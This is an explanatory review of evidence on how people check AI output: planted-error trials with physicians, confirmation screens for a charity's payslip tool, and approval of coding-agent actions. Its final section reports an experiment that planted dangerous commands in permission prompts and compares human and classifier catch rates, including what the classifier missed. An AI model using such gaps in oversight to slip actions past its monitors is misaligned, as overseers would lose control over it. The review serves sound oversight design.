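Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians who took part had already completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

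Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference works. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

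Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the most likely diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the physicians with flawed advice lost about 28 points on each of those three cases.

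These physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group that worked without AI advice, so the 14-point difference may reflect both wrong advice misleading one group and correct advice helping the other do better than it would have alone.

### Would wrong advice from any source do the same?

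In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source has this effect. If a laboratory report or a respected colleague suggested the wrong diagnosis, many doctors would presumably follow it, and nobody would call that automation bias.

Testing the objection takes two comparisons. One is between wrong AI advice and no advice, to show whether the advice does harm or merely fails to help. McKnight's Senior Living reports an earlier trial that included this comparison. Clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly without AI. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3. About four fifths of the gap between the two was therefore a drop below the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Adding an explanation to the biased predictions recovered only 2.3 points, which could have been due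 to chance.

Vicente (2025) also found harm in an experiment with 86 medical students who classified tissue samples for a fictitious disease. A simulated AI system gave one group accurate advice except on one type of sample, where it was always wrong. On that type, the group made more errors than students who had no advice, and continued to do so after the advice stopped.

The objection depends on the other comparison, between wrong advice from an AI system and the same wrong advice from a person. Neither of these experiments made that comparison, nor did Qazi's trial. Some indirect evidence supports the objection. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes research in which physicians accepted correct suggested diagnoses more readily than they rejected incorrect ones, whichever kind they saw first, which looks like a general tendency to accept suggestions.

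The objection seems fair about the cause. The trial shows that doctors follow wrong advice from ChatGPT, but not that they trust a machine more than they would trust a person. The cause hardly changes the risk for the charity, since the model writes the drafts and its errors go out either way, but it does affect the remedy. If advisers overrate AI in particular, telling them how often it fails may help. If any plausible suggestion keeps them from considering alternatives, the charity would do better to have them read the payslip and note the monthly income before they see the model's figure.

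### Making errors easier to notice

The Lahore team then tried a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received planted errors in three cases, but one group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, meant to give the physicians realistic expectations. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

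The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be very small or almost as large as the harm in the first trial. The physicians saw both cues together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because a physician can't use a general accuracy figure to decide which of six recommendations to doubt.

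This remedy probably looks more effective with planted errors than it would with a model's natural errors. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice on purpose, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same mistake. But a case misleading enough to fool one model may fool the others too, and the doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, Litvak's AI reviewers all missed some of the same errors.

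Researchers at MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tried marking doubtful passages within a text. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that there were 140 participants, all research professionals at Accenture, where Chakraborty is chief responsible AI officer. The participants had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries of company profiles from ChatGPT-generated text, and could use as much or as little of it as they liked.

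MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes three versions of the text. The first had no highlighting. The second marked possibly untrue statements in orange and listed below the text, in blue, anything requested in the prompt but missing from the output. The third added purple for statements that matched the prompt and reliable sources.

| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions marked | Correct statements marked as well |
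|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | no significant difference | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | no significant difference | 61% |

People without highlighting also missed more errors, 31% more in the first summary and 10% more in the second. Marking correct statements as well took far more time and did not increase the number of omissions detected. However, with 140 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate delay from the simpler version, which did not mark correct statements.

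The improvement on omissions is the most useful result, because omissions are the hardest errors to notice. The charity could use the same idea by listing under each draft the questions the letter should cover, such as whether the user has other jobs and how often they are paid. The list would help only with questions the charity had thought of beforehand.

Like the traffic light, the highlighting had an advantage that a real product would lack, because people helped decide what the hypothetical tool should mark. The researchers also left some planted errors unmarked to test attention, but the article gives no separate result for them. It therefore doesn't show whether readers check unmarked passages less carefully, which is the main danger of an imperfect highlighter.

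Even with highlighting, 60% to 80% of the finished text was identical to ChatGPT's. The groups found different numbers of errors, but gave almost the same answers when asked whether they now had a better idea of what errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Gosline interprets this as overconfidence. At the least, it means a company can't rely on its staff's own account of how well they catch errors.

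Citations, which many products attach so that readers can check a claim, can also mislead. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers of 46 physicians before and after they saw a language model's advice. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, a citation raised the chance that the physician would switch to the model's answer, from 34% to 77%. But when the physician was right and the model was wrong, a citation lowered the chance that the physician would keep the correct answer, from 92% to 35%. The physicians seem to have treated the presence of a source as a reason to believe the model's answer, whether or not it was correct.

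### When the checker makes good output worse

Reviewers' false corrections matter more as models improve. Much of the medical debate started with a result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources, and the other half had only conventional resources. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

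The physicians in this trial had a chatbot and asked it whatever they liked, rather than receiving the model's finished answer to approve or reject. Of the 50 physicians, 14 had used the chatbot at most once before. The researchers, by contrast, gave the model a carefully developed prompt together with the whole case. Some physicians may never have seen the answer that scored 92%, so the trial doesn't prove that doctors overrule good advice, although many people read it that way. It also doesn't give a false correction rate in the sense used for the charity.

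*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports that advice from a model raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician rejected the model's answer 64.6% of the time.

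These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a model must be wrong before review by such physicians reduces errors. The estimate assumes that the physicians' own accuracy is 70.8% whether the model is right or wrong, and that they never abandon an answer on which they and the model agree. They would then reject about 10% of the model's correct answers (29.2% × 35.7%) and correct about 46% of its wrong ones (70.8% × 64.6%). At those rates, the check breaks even when the model is wrong about 19% of the time. If the model is wrong less often than that, the review adds more errors than it removes. Questions that are hard for a model are often hard for doctors too, which would lower both rates, so the real threshold could be above or below 19%.

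In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made the general case against human review in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that once AI alone is reliably better than doctors alone, a doctor who corrects it will probably make the results worse. Their main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. When people were better than the AI, combining the two improved on the people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI.

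The essay offers two explanations. First, people often distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate than they are, and experts distrust it most. Second, they may lose their skill at judging cases as they leave more of them to the machine. The first explanation seems to conflict with the experiments with planted errors, in which doctors trusted the AI too much. But the same doctor may resist advice that contradicts a firm opinion and accept advice when she has no opinion yet.

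Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases and that a few recent studies found that doctors did as well as AI or better. Two of the four also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

Other recent work is more favourable to collaboration, though much of it addresses a different question. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with a language model outperformed clinicians without one on several diagnostic measures. The size of the benefit varied widely, and the risk of bias was substantial. It also cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave its opinion either before or after the physician. Physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but the physician and the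 AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points to signs that the benefits grow when doctors are trained in AI or when the product builds collaboration into their work.

These results do not contradict the essay. A doctor with AI usually does better than a doctor without it, which is a reason to give doctors the tool. But a hospital deciding whether a person must approve the AI's output needs to compare a doctor using AI with the AI alone, and the evidence that the doctor improves results is much weaker.

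Part of the apparent damage may come from the scoring. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) had nine primary care physicians review AI recommendations. Their overall adherence to evidence-based practice rose to 70.0%, and very few of their edits made things worse, though they did not adopt every suggestion. A doctor has to consider money, the length of the visit and what can wait until the next one, while a model can list every textbook test and specialist referral without those constraints. If an answer key rewards the full list, a doctor who sensibly deletes a low-value test loses a mark, and the experiment records a false correction even though the deletion might benefit the patient.

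The average score also doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is. A reviewer who makes ten answers slightly worse but stops one that advised putting a child with ketoacidosis to bed has lowered the score but probably prevented harm. In a written case, the doctor and the model also have the same information, but the charity's adviser can telephone the user and learn about the Saturday job, which no model could have found in the file. The case for dropping human review is strongest where the reviewer can add only a second opinion.

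### From planted errors to live work

Unlike observers of a live service, researchers who plant errors in an experiment know where every error is, so they can calculate the catch rate. If they also assign people to different screens at random, they can tell which screen works better. Researchers have used the same method to test other checks, for example by planting a harmful command among the requests that an AI agent makes to its user.

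The catch rate may not carry over to ordinary work, partly because errors are far more common in the experiments. Biro and colleagues put errors in four of 18 drafts, and Qazi's team put them in three of six recommendations for the group with flawed advice. If the low-prevalence effect also applies to drafts, reviewers who meet an error in one draft out of 25 will catch a smaller share of them than the physicians in these studies did. Frequent errors can also make physicians suspicious, so one who spots two absurd recommendations among six may start to distrust the other four.

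Other differences have the opposite effect. A physician in a simulation knows that no patient will be harmed, doesn't know the person who wrote the message, and can't call to ask a question. Responsibility for a real patient might make her more careful, though a full inbox might make her less careful.

Researchers also choose which errors to plant. Biro's catch rate of one third is an average over four errors: a misspelt drug, outdated vaccination advice and two missed emergencies. A service whose model mostly confuses pay periods would need to plant that kind of error to measure how often its reviewers catch it.

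*Augmentation or erosion?* uses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues to discuss how far such results generalize. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was correct, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The review considers the comparison sound but warns against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and the radiologists were responding only to what they believed was its advice.

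Evidence from live care is scarcer, and some of it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. The researchers trained a program to tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and it did little better than guessing. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also did not differ significantly between the two groups. These results are good evidence against wholesale copying. They are much weaker evidence about how often doctors catch the chatbot's errors, since a handful of copied errors among many sound notes would hardly change the overall pattern.

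A service can estimate its own catch rate more accurately by planting errors in its live queue, few enough that errors stay rare overall. Evans and colleagues did this with cancer cases in routine mammogram screening. The charity could give its advisers an invented letter with a known mistake every day or two, and have the software hold the letter back if an adviser approves it. Collecting 100 decisions at that rate would take several months, and an observed catch rate of one third would still be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

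## Experiments and surveys on users who confirm information

The physicians in those experiments had the expertise to judge a draft, but little beyond the draft and a written case to judge it by. An end user is usually in the opposite position: she lacks the expertise, but she knows her own name, income or order better than any reviewer. How much she can catch depends on what the service asks her to confirm:

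- **Facts she knows.** The charity's user can correct an error about her Saturday job or her pay period without looking anything up.
- **Facts she can check against a document.** She may not remember her exact pay before tax, but she can compare the extracted figure with her payslip.
- **Judgements she can't check.** Whether a one-off bonus counts as income for the housing supplement depends on rules she has never read. If she confirms that it does, the charity has a record of her answer but no better reason to believe it.

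*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with AI errors, describes a study in which members of the public used language models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. They did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources. The study shows that adding a lay user to a capable model can lower the quality of the result, but it does not measure checking alone, because the problem could have arisen anywhere in the conversation.

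A single line on a screen can mix all three kinds. "Your monthly income is £1,500" combines a figure printed on the payslip, a pay period the user knows, and a judgement about what the rules count as income, so a "yes" doesn't show which parts the user checked.

### Asking directly, or repeating the value and moving on

Designers of telephone systems faced this problem long before language models, because their software often misheard callers. They developed two ways of checking. In *explicit confirmation*, the system asks a question whose only purpose is to check a value: "Your employer pays you every four weeks. Is that right?" In *implicit confirmation*, it repeats the value inside the next question: "How much did you earn in those four weeks?" If the value is right, the caller simply answers and loses no time. If it is wrong, she has to object to something the system didn't ask about.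 (A permission request from an AI agent is also explicit, but it concerns an action, not a fact.)

Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, studied 120 calls to two Dutch train-timetable systems. In one call, a passenger asked for a train from Eindhoven to Reuver, and the system asked what day they wanted to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum. If the passenger had just named a day, they would have accepted the wrong station. When an implicit confirmation like this contained an error, callers needed an average of 7.1 words to respond, compared with 3.4 for an explicit one. Some of the errors arose because the systems assumed that everyone wanted to travel that day, much as a language model might assume that wages are monthly. Callers reacted to these errors as they did to speech recognition errors.

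In *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, Bohus (2007) examined how often people object at all by analysing 449 sessions with a telephone system for booking conference rooms. He also counted values that the system mentioned in passing rather than for confirmation.

| How the system presented the value | Wrong values that callers tried to correct at once | Correct values that callers tried to change |
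|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | 250 of 279 (90%) | 0 of 1,159 |
| Implicit confirmation | 111 of 229 (48%) | 2 of 554 |
| Mention in passing | 138 of 457 (30%) | 11 of 2,725 |

These callers almost never objected to a correct value (right-hand column), whereas the experts in *EduPanel* wrongly flagged 10% of correct outputs. The callers' low rate of false alarms is the best argument for asking users about their own affairs.

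The wording may not explain the whole measured difference between explicit and implicit confirmation, because the two methods dealt with somewhat different errors. The system usually used explicit confirmation when its confidence in the recognized speech was low, and implicit confirmation when it was fairly high. It chose between them at random only a fifth of the time.

Callers who didn't correct an error immediately may still have noticed it. Of the 118 errors they left uncorrected right after an implicit confirmation, they tried to correct 49 later, including 47 that would otherwise have stopped them from completing their task. They mostly ignored harmless errors, such as a whiteboard they hadn't requested. Only 14 errors that mattered were never corrected. This behaviour is sensible if users know which errors matter, but a user who doesn't know that the housing supplement depends on *monthly*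 income has no reason to object to that word.

Explicit confirmation questions catch more errors, but people tire of them. *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004) found that users preferred one confirmation at the end when the system had made no mistakes, and explicit confirmation when it had. *Lexical Acquisition during Dialogues through Implicit Confirmation* (Komatani, Ono and colleagues, 2022) found that repeating the same type of question annoyed people even when its content was correct.

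Krahmer and colleagues recommend starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit questions as soon as the user's replies suggest a problem. *Requesting confirmation*, guidance for designers from the speech-software supplier Nuance, reserves implicit confirmation for cases where confidence is high and an error would do little harm. It advises an explicit question before any action that the application can't undo. By that standard, the charity should explicitly ask the user to confirm their income even when the model's confidence seems high, because a wrong figure could leave the user with a debt.

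A user's correction can also fail. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) describes a newer speech system that asks users about the words it recognised with the least confidence. In one conversation, its questions reduced the share of wrong words from 41.0% to 2.4%. In another, the user spelt out "D-U-N-Z-O" and the system produced "Zoe". Typing the correction avoids mishearing, but if a language model processes it, the service should still show the user what it stored.

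### Checking answers against a source

When users don't know a fact, the product has to give them something to check it against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three ways of doing so. They recruited 162 American adults online and randomly assigned 54 to each. Participants read a table of details, such as where a study took place and what it found, that a language model had extracted from three popular-science articles about threatened animals. They marked each of 15 answers as correct or incorrect.

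On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The model's original answers were all accurate, so the researchers had it write plausible false ones, which they then edited to match the true answers in format and detail. One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer and the name of the field, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

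| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Implied catch rate | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Implied false alarms on correct answers | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because it did not differ significantly between the groups, even though people with explanations accepted well over half of the wrong answers and people with passages accepted about a fifth. The explanation group made up for this by accepting nearly all the correct answers. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements.

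Passages kept accuracy close to that of the full article and took 28% less time, but they also produced the most false alarms. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected an answer when the passages didn't contain enough to settle it. False alarms would matter more in a service with fewer errors. If these rates held for the charity's 1,000 answers a day, of which 40 are wrong, people would catch about 32 errors and question about 150 correct answers with passages, compared with 16 and about 18 with explanations. Passages are still the better choice if questioning an answer only prompts a second look, but not if every rejected answer creates a new case for an adviser.

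For short facts, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. A payslip screen shows mostly short facts.

The researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. But participants had read that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct and report its judgement. Explanations that gave the case for and against an answer might do less harm. The experiment is still a realistic warning, because a model asked to explain its own output may well produce a defence of it.

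These catch rates are also likely to be higher than ordinary users would achieve. Participants had to click a button to see the supporting material, and the researchers discarded the results for any article where a participant had hardly used it. They also replaced participants who had results for two or more articles excluded, whereas a real service can't replace its careless users.

### Wrong values in pre-filled forms

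The participants in that experiment gained nothing from a wrong answer, but the charity's user might, because a figure below £1,600 appears to entitle her to the supplement. If she doesn't correct a wrong figure, she may have missed the error or noticed it and kept quiet.

Fonseca and Grimshaw (2017), in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, ran an online experiment in 2015 that helps to separate the two. They gave 554 working adults in the UK a fictitious taxpayer's income and expenses and asked them to complete a tax return. Participants kept real money according to what remained after tax and any fines. They could gain up to £13.56 by declaring nothing, with a chance of an audit that never exceeded 10%. Each saw one of seven versions of the form, which differed in how they treated the box for self-employment income:

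| Income box | Participants who declared correctly | Average taxable amount declared |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 68% | 58,629 |
| Correct value | 73% | 61,936 |
| Value too high | 39% | 67,711 |
| Value too low | 46% | 49,456 |
| Too low, locked until the user ticks a box | 30% | 44,547 |
| Too low, message always on screen | 46% | 52,190 |
| Too low, message only after a low entry | 57% | 55,660 |

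The amounts are in the experiment's own currency, and the percentages come from the paper's statistical model. A correct pre-filled value raised the share of participants who filled in that box correctly from 75% to 99%. A pre-filled value that was too high or too low made correct returns much less common.

The version with too high a value is the most informative about inattention, because the 28 people who left it unchanged each lost about £5 and could not benefit. In the version with too low a value, 27 people left the error in place, also about a third of their group. Since greed can't explain the overpayments, many of the people who left the low value probably also failed to notice it or trusted the form.

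Dishonesty also mattered. Of the 43 people who under-declared when the value was too low, only 15 accepted it and were otherwise honest. The other 28 changed the figure to another false one, cheated elsewhere on the form, or did both. Fonseca and Grimshaw suggest that people may take a wrong value as a sign that the tax authority is incompetent or doesn't know the truth. Some of the 15 may also have been dishonest, since some people find it easier to leave a false figure alone than to type one.

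The researchers tried three remedies for the low value. Locking the field until the participant ticked a box made things worse, because it added work for anyone who wanted to correct the figure. The other two remedies used a message saying that most people in the same circumstances entered more than 40,000 and that lower figures were more likely to lead to an audit. The message had no reliable effect when it was always on screen, but when it appeared only after someone entered less than 40,000, the average amount declared rose significantly, almost to the level of the blank form.

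The message increased the amount people declared, but the rise in correct returns, from 46% to 57%, could be due to chance. It also made honest participants take 45 seconds longer. Fonseca and Grimshaw compared each message with the form that had none, not with the other message, so the advantage of responding to the entry is less firmly established than the message's effect on declared income.

People may also overlook what a form leaves out. The paper cites Kotakorpi and Laamanen, who found in Finnish tax records that taxpayers with pre-filled returns became less likely to report deductions that weren't already filled in. They could not tell whether the returns were accurate, but their finding gives the charity a reason to ask separately about other jobs, because a user who sees one employer listed may assume they need to report only one.

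### What people say about their own checking

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes.

Most errors could still get through, because the 75% would include someone who checks only one answer in ten. Only 13% said they always check. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which would not help with a plausible figure such as £1,500. A quarter mentioned comparing the answer with another source. Those who didn't check often said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking would defeat the purpose of using it.

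Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it, which such questions combine. A person can suspect an error and not check, or check and find nothing. They consider satisfaction and confidence poor evidence of sound decisions, and recommend recording what people do, such as whether they open the source or revise the answer. In one experiment cited in their review, a warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

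The survey's respondents did not like such warnings either. They preferred wording that told them to check the results, and some asked how to do this. Their preference does not show that the wording works, but asking for instructions is reasonable. "Compare this figure with the line marked 'gross pay' on your payslip" gives the user a specific check to make, unlike a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

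### A confirmation screen for the payslip

The charity's screen needs to establish how much the user earned, over what period, and whether she has other income. The heading can include the employer's name without a question about it, since a misspelling there wouldn't affect the answer. The charity should not use the screen to ask whether she qualifies.

| Item | What the user sees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
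| Pay before tax | £1,500 in a box she can edit, next to an enlarged image of that line of the payslip | Evidence supports showing source text; using a photograph is inference |
| Pay period | The dates on the payslip, with a choice of one week, two weeks, four weeks, a calendar month or "I don't know", and nothing selected | Inference from the harm done by wrong pre-filled values |
| Other work | "Did you have any other paid work between 2 and 29 March?" Yes, no or "I don't know" | Inference, with indirect support from the Finnish tax records |
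| Monthly income | £1,625, with the calculation (1,500 × 13 ÷ 12) | Inference |

Each item with a question needs its own answer. A single "Everything is correct" button would be quicker, but it would let the user confirm the amount and overlook the period. Ordinary code should convert four-weekly pay into monthly pay, because the user can't be expected to know how the charity does it.

The image of the payslip should be visible beside the figure without a click, because Irons and colleagues put their supporting material behind a button and had to discard results from people who hardly used it. The image must show the payslip's dates and column headings, since a close-up of "£1,500.00" would seem to confirm the model's mistake. The study's results also support leaving out model-written reasons for believing the figure, at least those that argue only in its favour.

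Editing the amount should take one click. The study of the locked tax form is direct evidence against making corrections harder, although its users were completing a fictional tax return.

Requiring the user to type every value would prevent her from accepting the model's figure by default, but it would also lose the benefit of correct pre-filled values. Only 75% of the tax experiment's participants entered the right income in a blank box, though some of the rest were cheating. A reasonable compromise is to require retyping only when the photograph is blurred, two separate readings disagree, or the figure doesn't fit the payslip's running total for the year. The user should type the amount before she sees the model's reading. If the two differ, the screen can show both beside the image, with a prompt to look again. No experiment described here tested this rule. It would miss high-confidence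 errors that fit everything else on the payslip, which is why the screen shows everyone a question about the pay period, whatever the model's confidence.

The software could show a message when the user's answer contradicts the document. If she selects "a calendar month" but the payslip covers 28 days, the screen could point this out and ask whether her employer pays her every four weeks. The tax experiment offers some support for showing a message only when it is needed, but its message also threatened an audit, which may account for part of the effect. The payslip message also won't appear if the software misreads the dates as a full month.

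The recommendation to include an "I don't know" option is also an inference. Irons and colleagues offered only a tick or a cross, so an unsure participant had to guess. If users guessed on the charity's screen, neither the adviser nor the staff who later audit the extracted fields could tell a guess from a confirmed fact. "I don't know" should send the case to an adviser along with the unanswered question. Some users will choose it to save effort. If one in ten did, the advisers would have 100 extra cases a day, or nearly seven hours of work at four minutes each. To reduce this extra work, the screen should first tell the user where on the payslip to look.

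Even with a well-designed screen, an adviser can't tell from the answer alone whether a user who wrongly selects "a calendar month" is mistaken or hoping to qualify. The adviser should therefore check the answer against the payslip whenever an error would bring the user under the limit. The screen could also include a warning that the benefits office may reclaim money paid because of a wrong figure. That would give users a reason to check the figure and correct it, whether the error was accidental or deliberate, but the charity would have to test whether the warning changes what they enter.

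## Approving an AI agent's actions: a large experiment and usage records

To approve an agent's action, a user has to predict what it will do, often from a single line of text, rather than answer a question about her own life, such as what her pay period is. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from *coding agents*, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public interface for developers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

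### What a permission prompt asks

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how much Claude Code, the company's coding agent, may do without asking. In manual mode, the agent can read files in the project folder but asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The prompt shows the proposed action, and the programmer allows or rejects it. In bypass mode, nearly everything runs without a prompt.

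Suppose the charity's programmer asks the agent to delete some old generated files and rebuild the website, and the agent asks to run "make clean && make". Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, use this command to show how little a user may learn from a prompt. In one project the command deletes only files that the computer can generate again, while in another it deletes the source code and its entire history. The prompt would look the same in both because the list of things to delete is in a separate file.

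The programmer therefore has to judge what the command will do in this project and whether that is what she wanted. She is the best judge of what she wanted, but working out what the command will do may take several minutes of reading, and another prompt may arrive before she has finished.

Claude Code's *auto mode* hands most of these decisions to a second AI model, the *classifier*. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. The classifier reviews riskier actions, such as running commands, and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the user's request. The agent then usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. New sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode.

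### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on action approval described here. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the prompt's text had changed.

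The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Approval fatigue would produce that drop, but the article doesn't say whether the researchers randomized the timing of the test. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the poor result, since people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

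The experiment is more realistic than the studies of physicians in one respect, because each person met only one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. It is less realistic in another, because the testers were not working on their own code. They had nothing to lose, and some may have assumed that a test environment could not be harmed. Programmers might react differently to a command that would delete their own database. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the dangerous command was obvious, which made it easier to spot than a subtle one.

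Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because prompts slow its product down. Vorwerck (2026), writing for the company in *Running auto mode in production*, says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. None of the independent studies discussed below repeats the experiment. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for moderate design flaws to reverse, but people who care about the project could well catch several times as many dangerous commands as these testers did.

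The catch rate also doesn't measure false blocks, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. In a separate test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them.

### What a person adds behind the classifier

A cautious company might want both checks, with a person approving whatever the classifier lets through. Anthropic's figures show how much that would have helped in the experiment. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

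| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder than average for people. If the 1,053 cases were separate tests, the probability of a shortfall this large arising by chance would be less than 1%. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and a single command that nearly everyone missed could account for much of the shortfall.

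Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). If the two checks had failed independently, the share would have reached about 90.5%. The overlap between the checks therefore matters less than the testers' low catch rate. A reviewer who stopped half of the commands the classifier missed would prevent 58 dangerous commands instead of six.

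Having a person read everything the classifier allows would add a lot of work. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, which is an invented figure. At the rates in the experiment, the reviewer would stop one dangerous command in about 175,000 requests. At five seconds per request, that would take more than 240 hours. The low-prevalence effect could lower the reviewer's catch rate further.

A human check behind a classifier could still be useful, but the person would need fewer requests, more information about each one, or knowledge that the classifier lacks. A prompt that appears only after the classifier has blocked an action several times reduces the number of requests and warns the user that something may be wrong.

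### What approval rates can and can't show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company infers that many users click by reflex, which may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish it.

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, almost the same as the 100% approved by someone who doesn't read them. A rate of 97% could come from attentive users whose agents mostly make sensible requests, and the other 3% may be rejections of clumsy but harmless commands. Telling careful reviewers from careless ones requires planted errors, like the one in the experiment.

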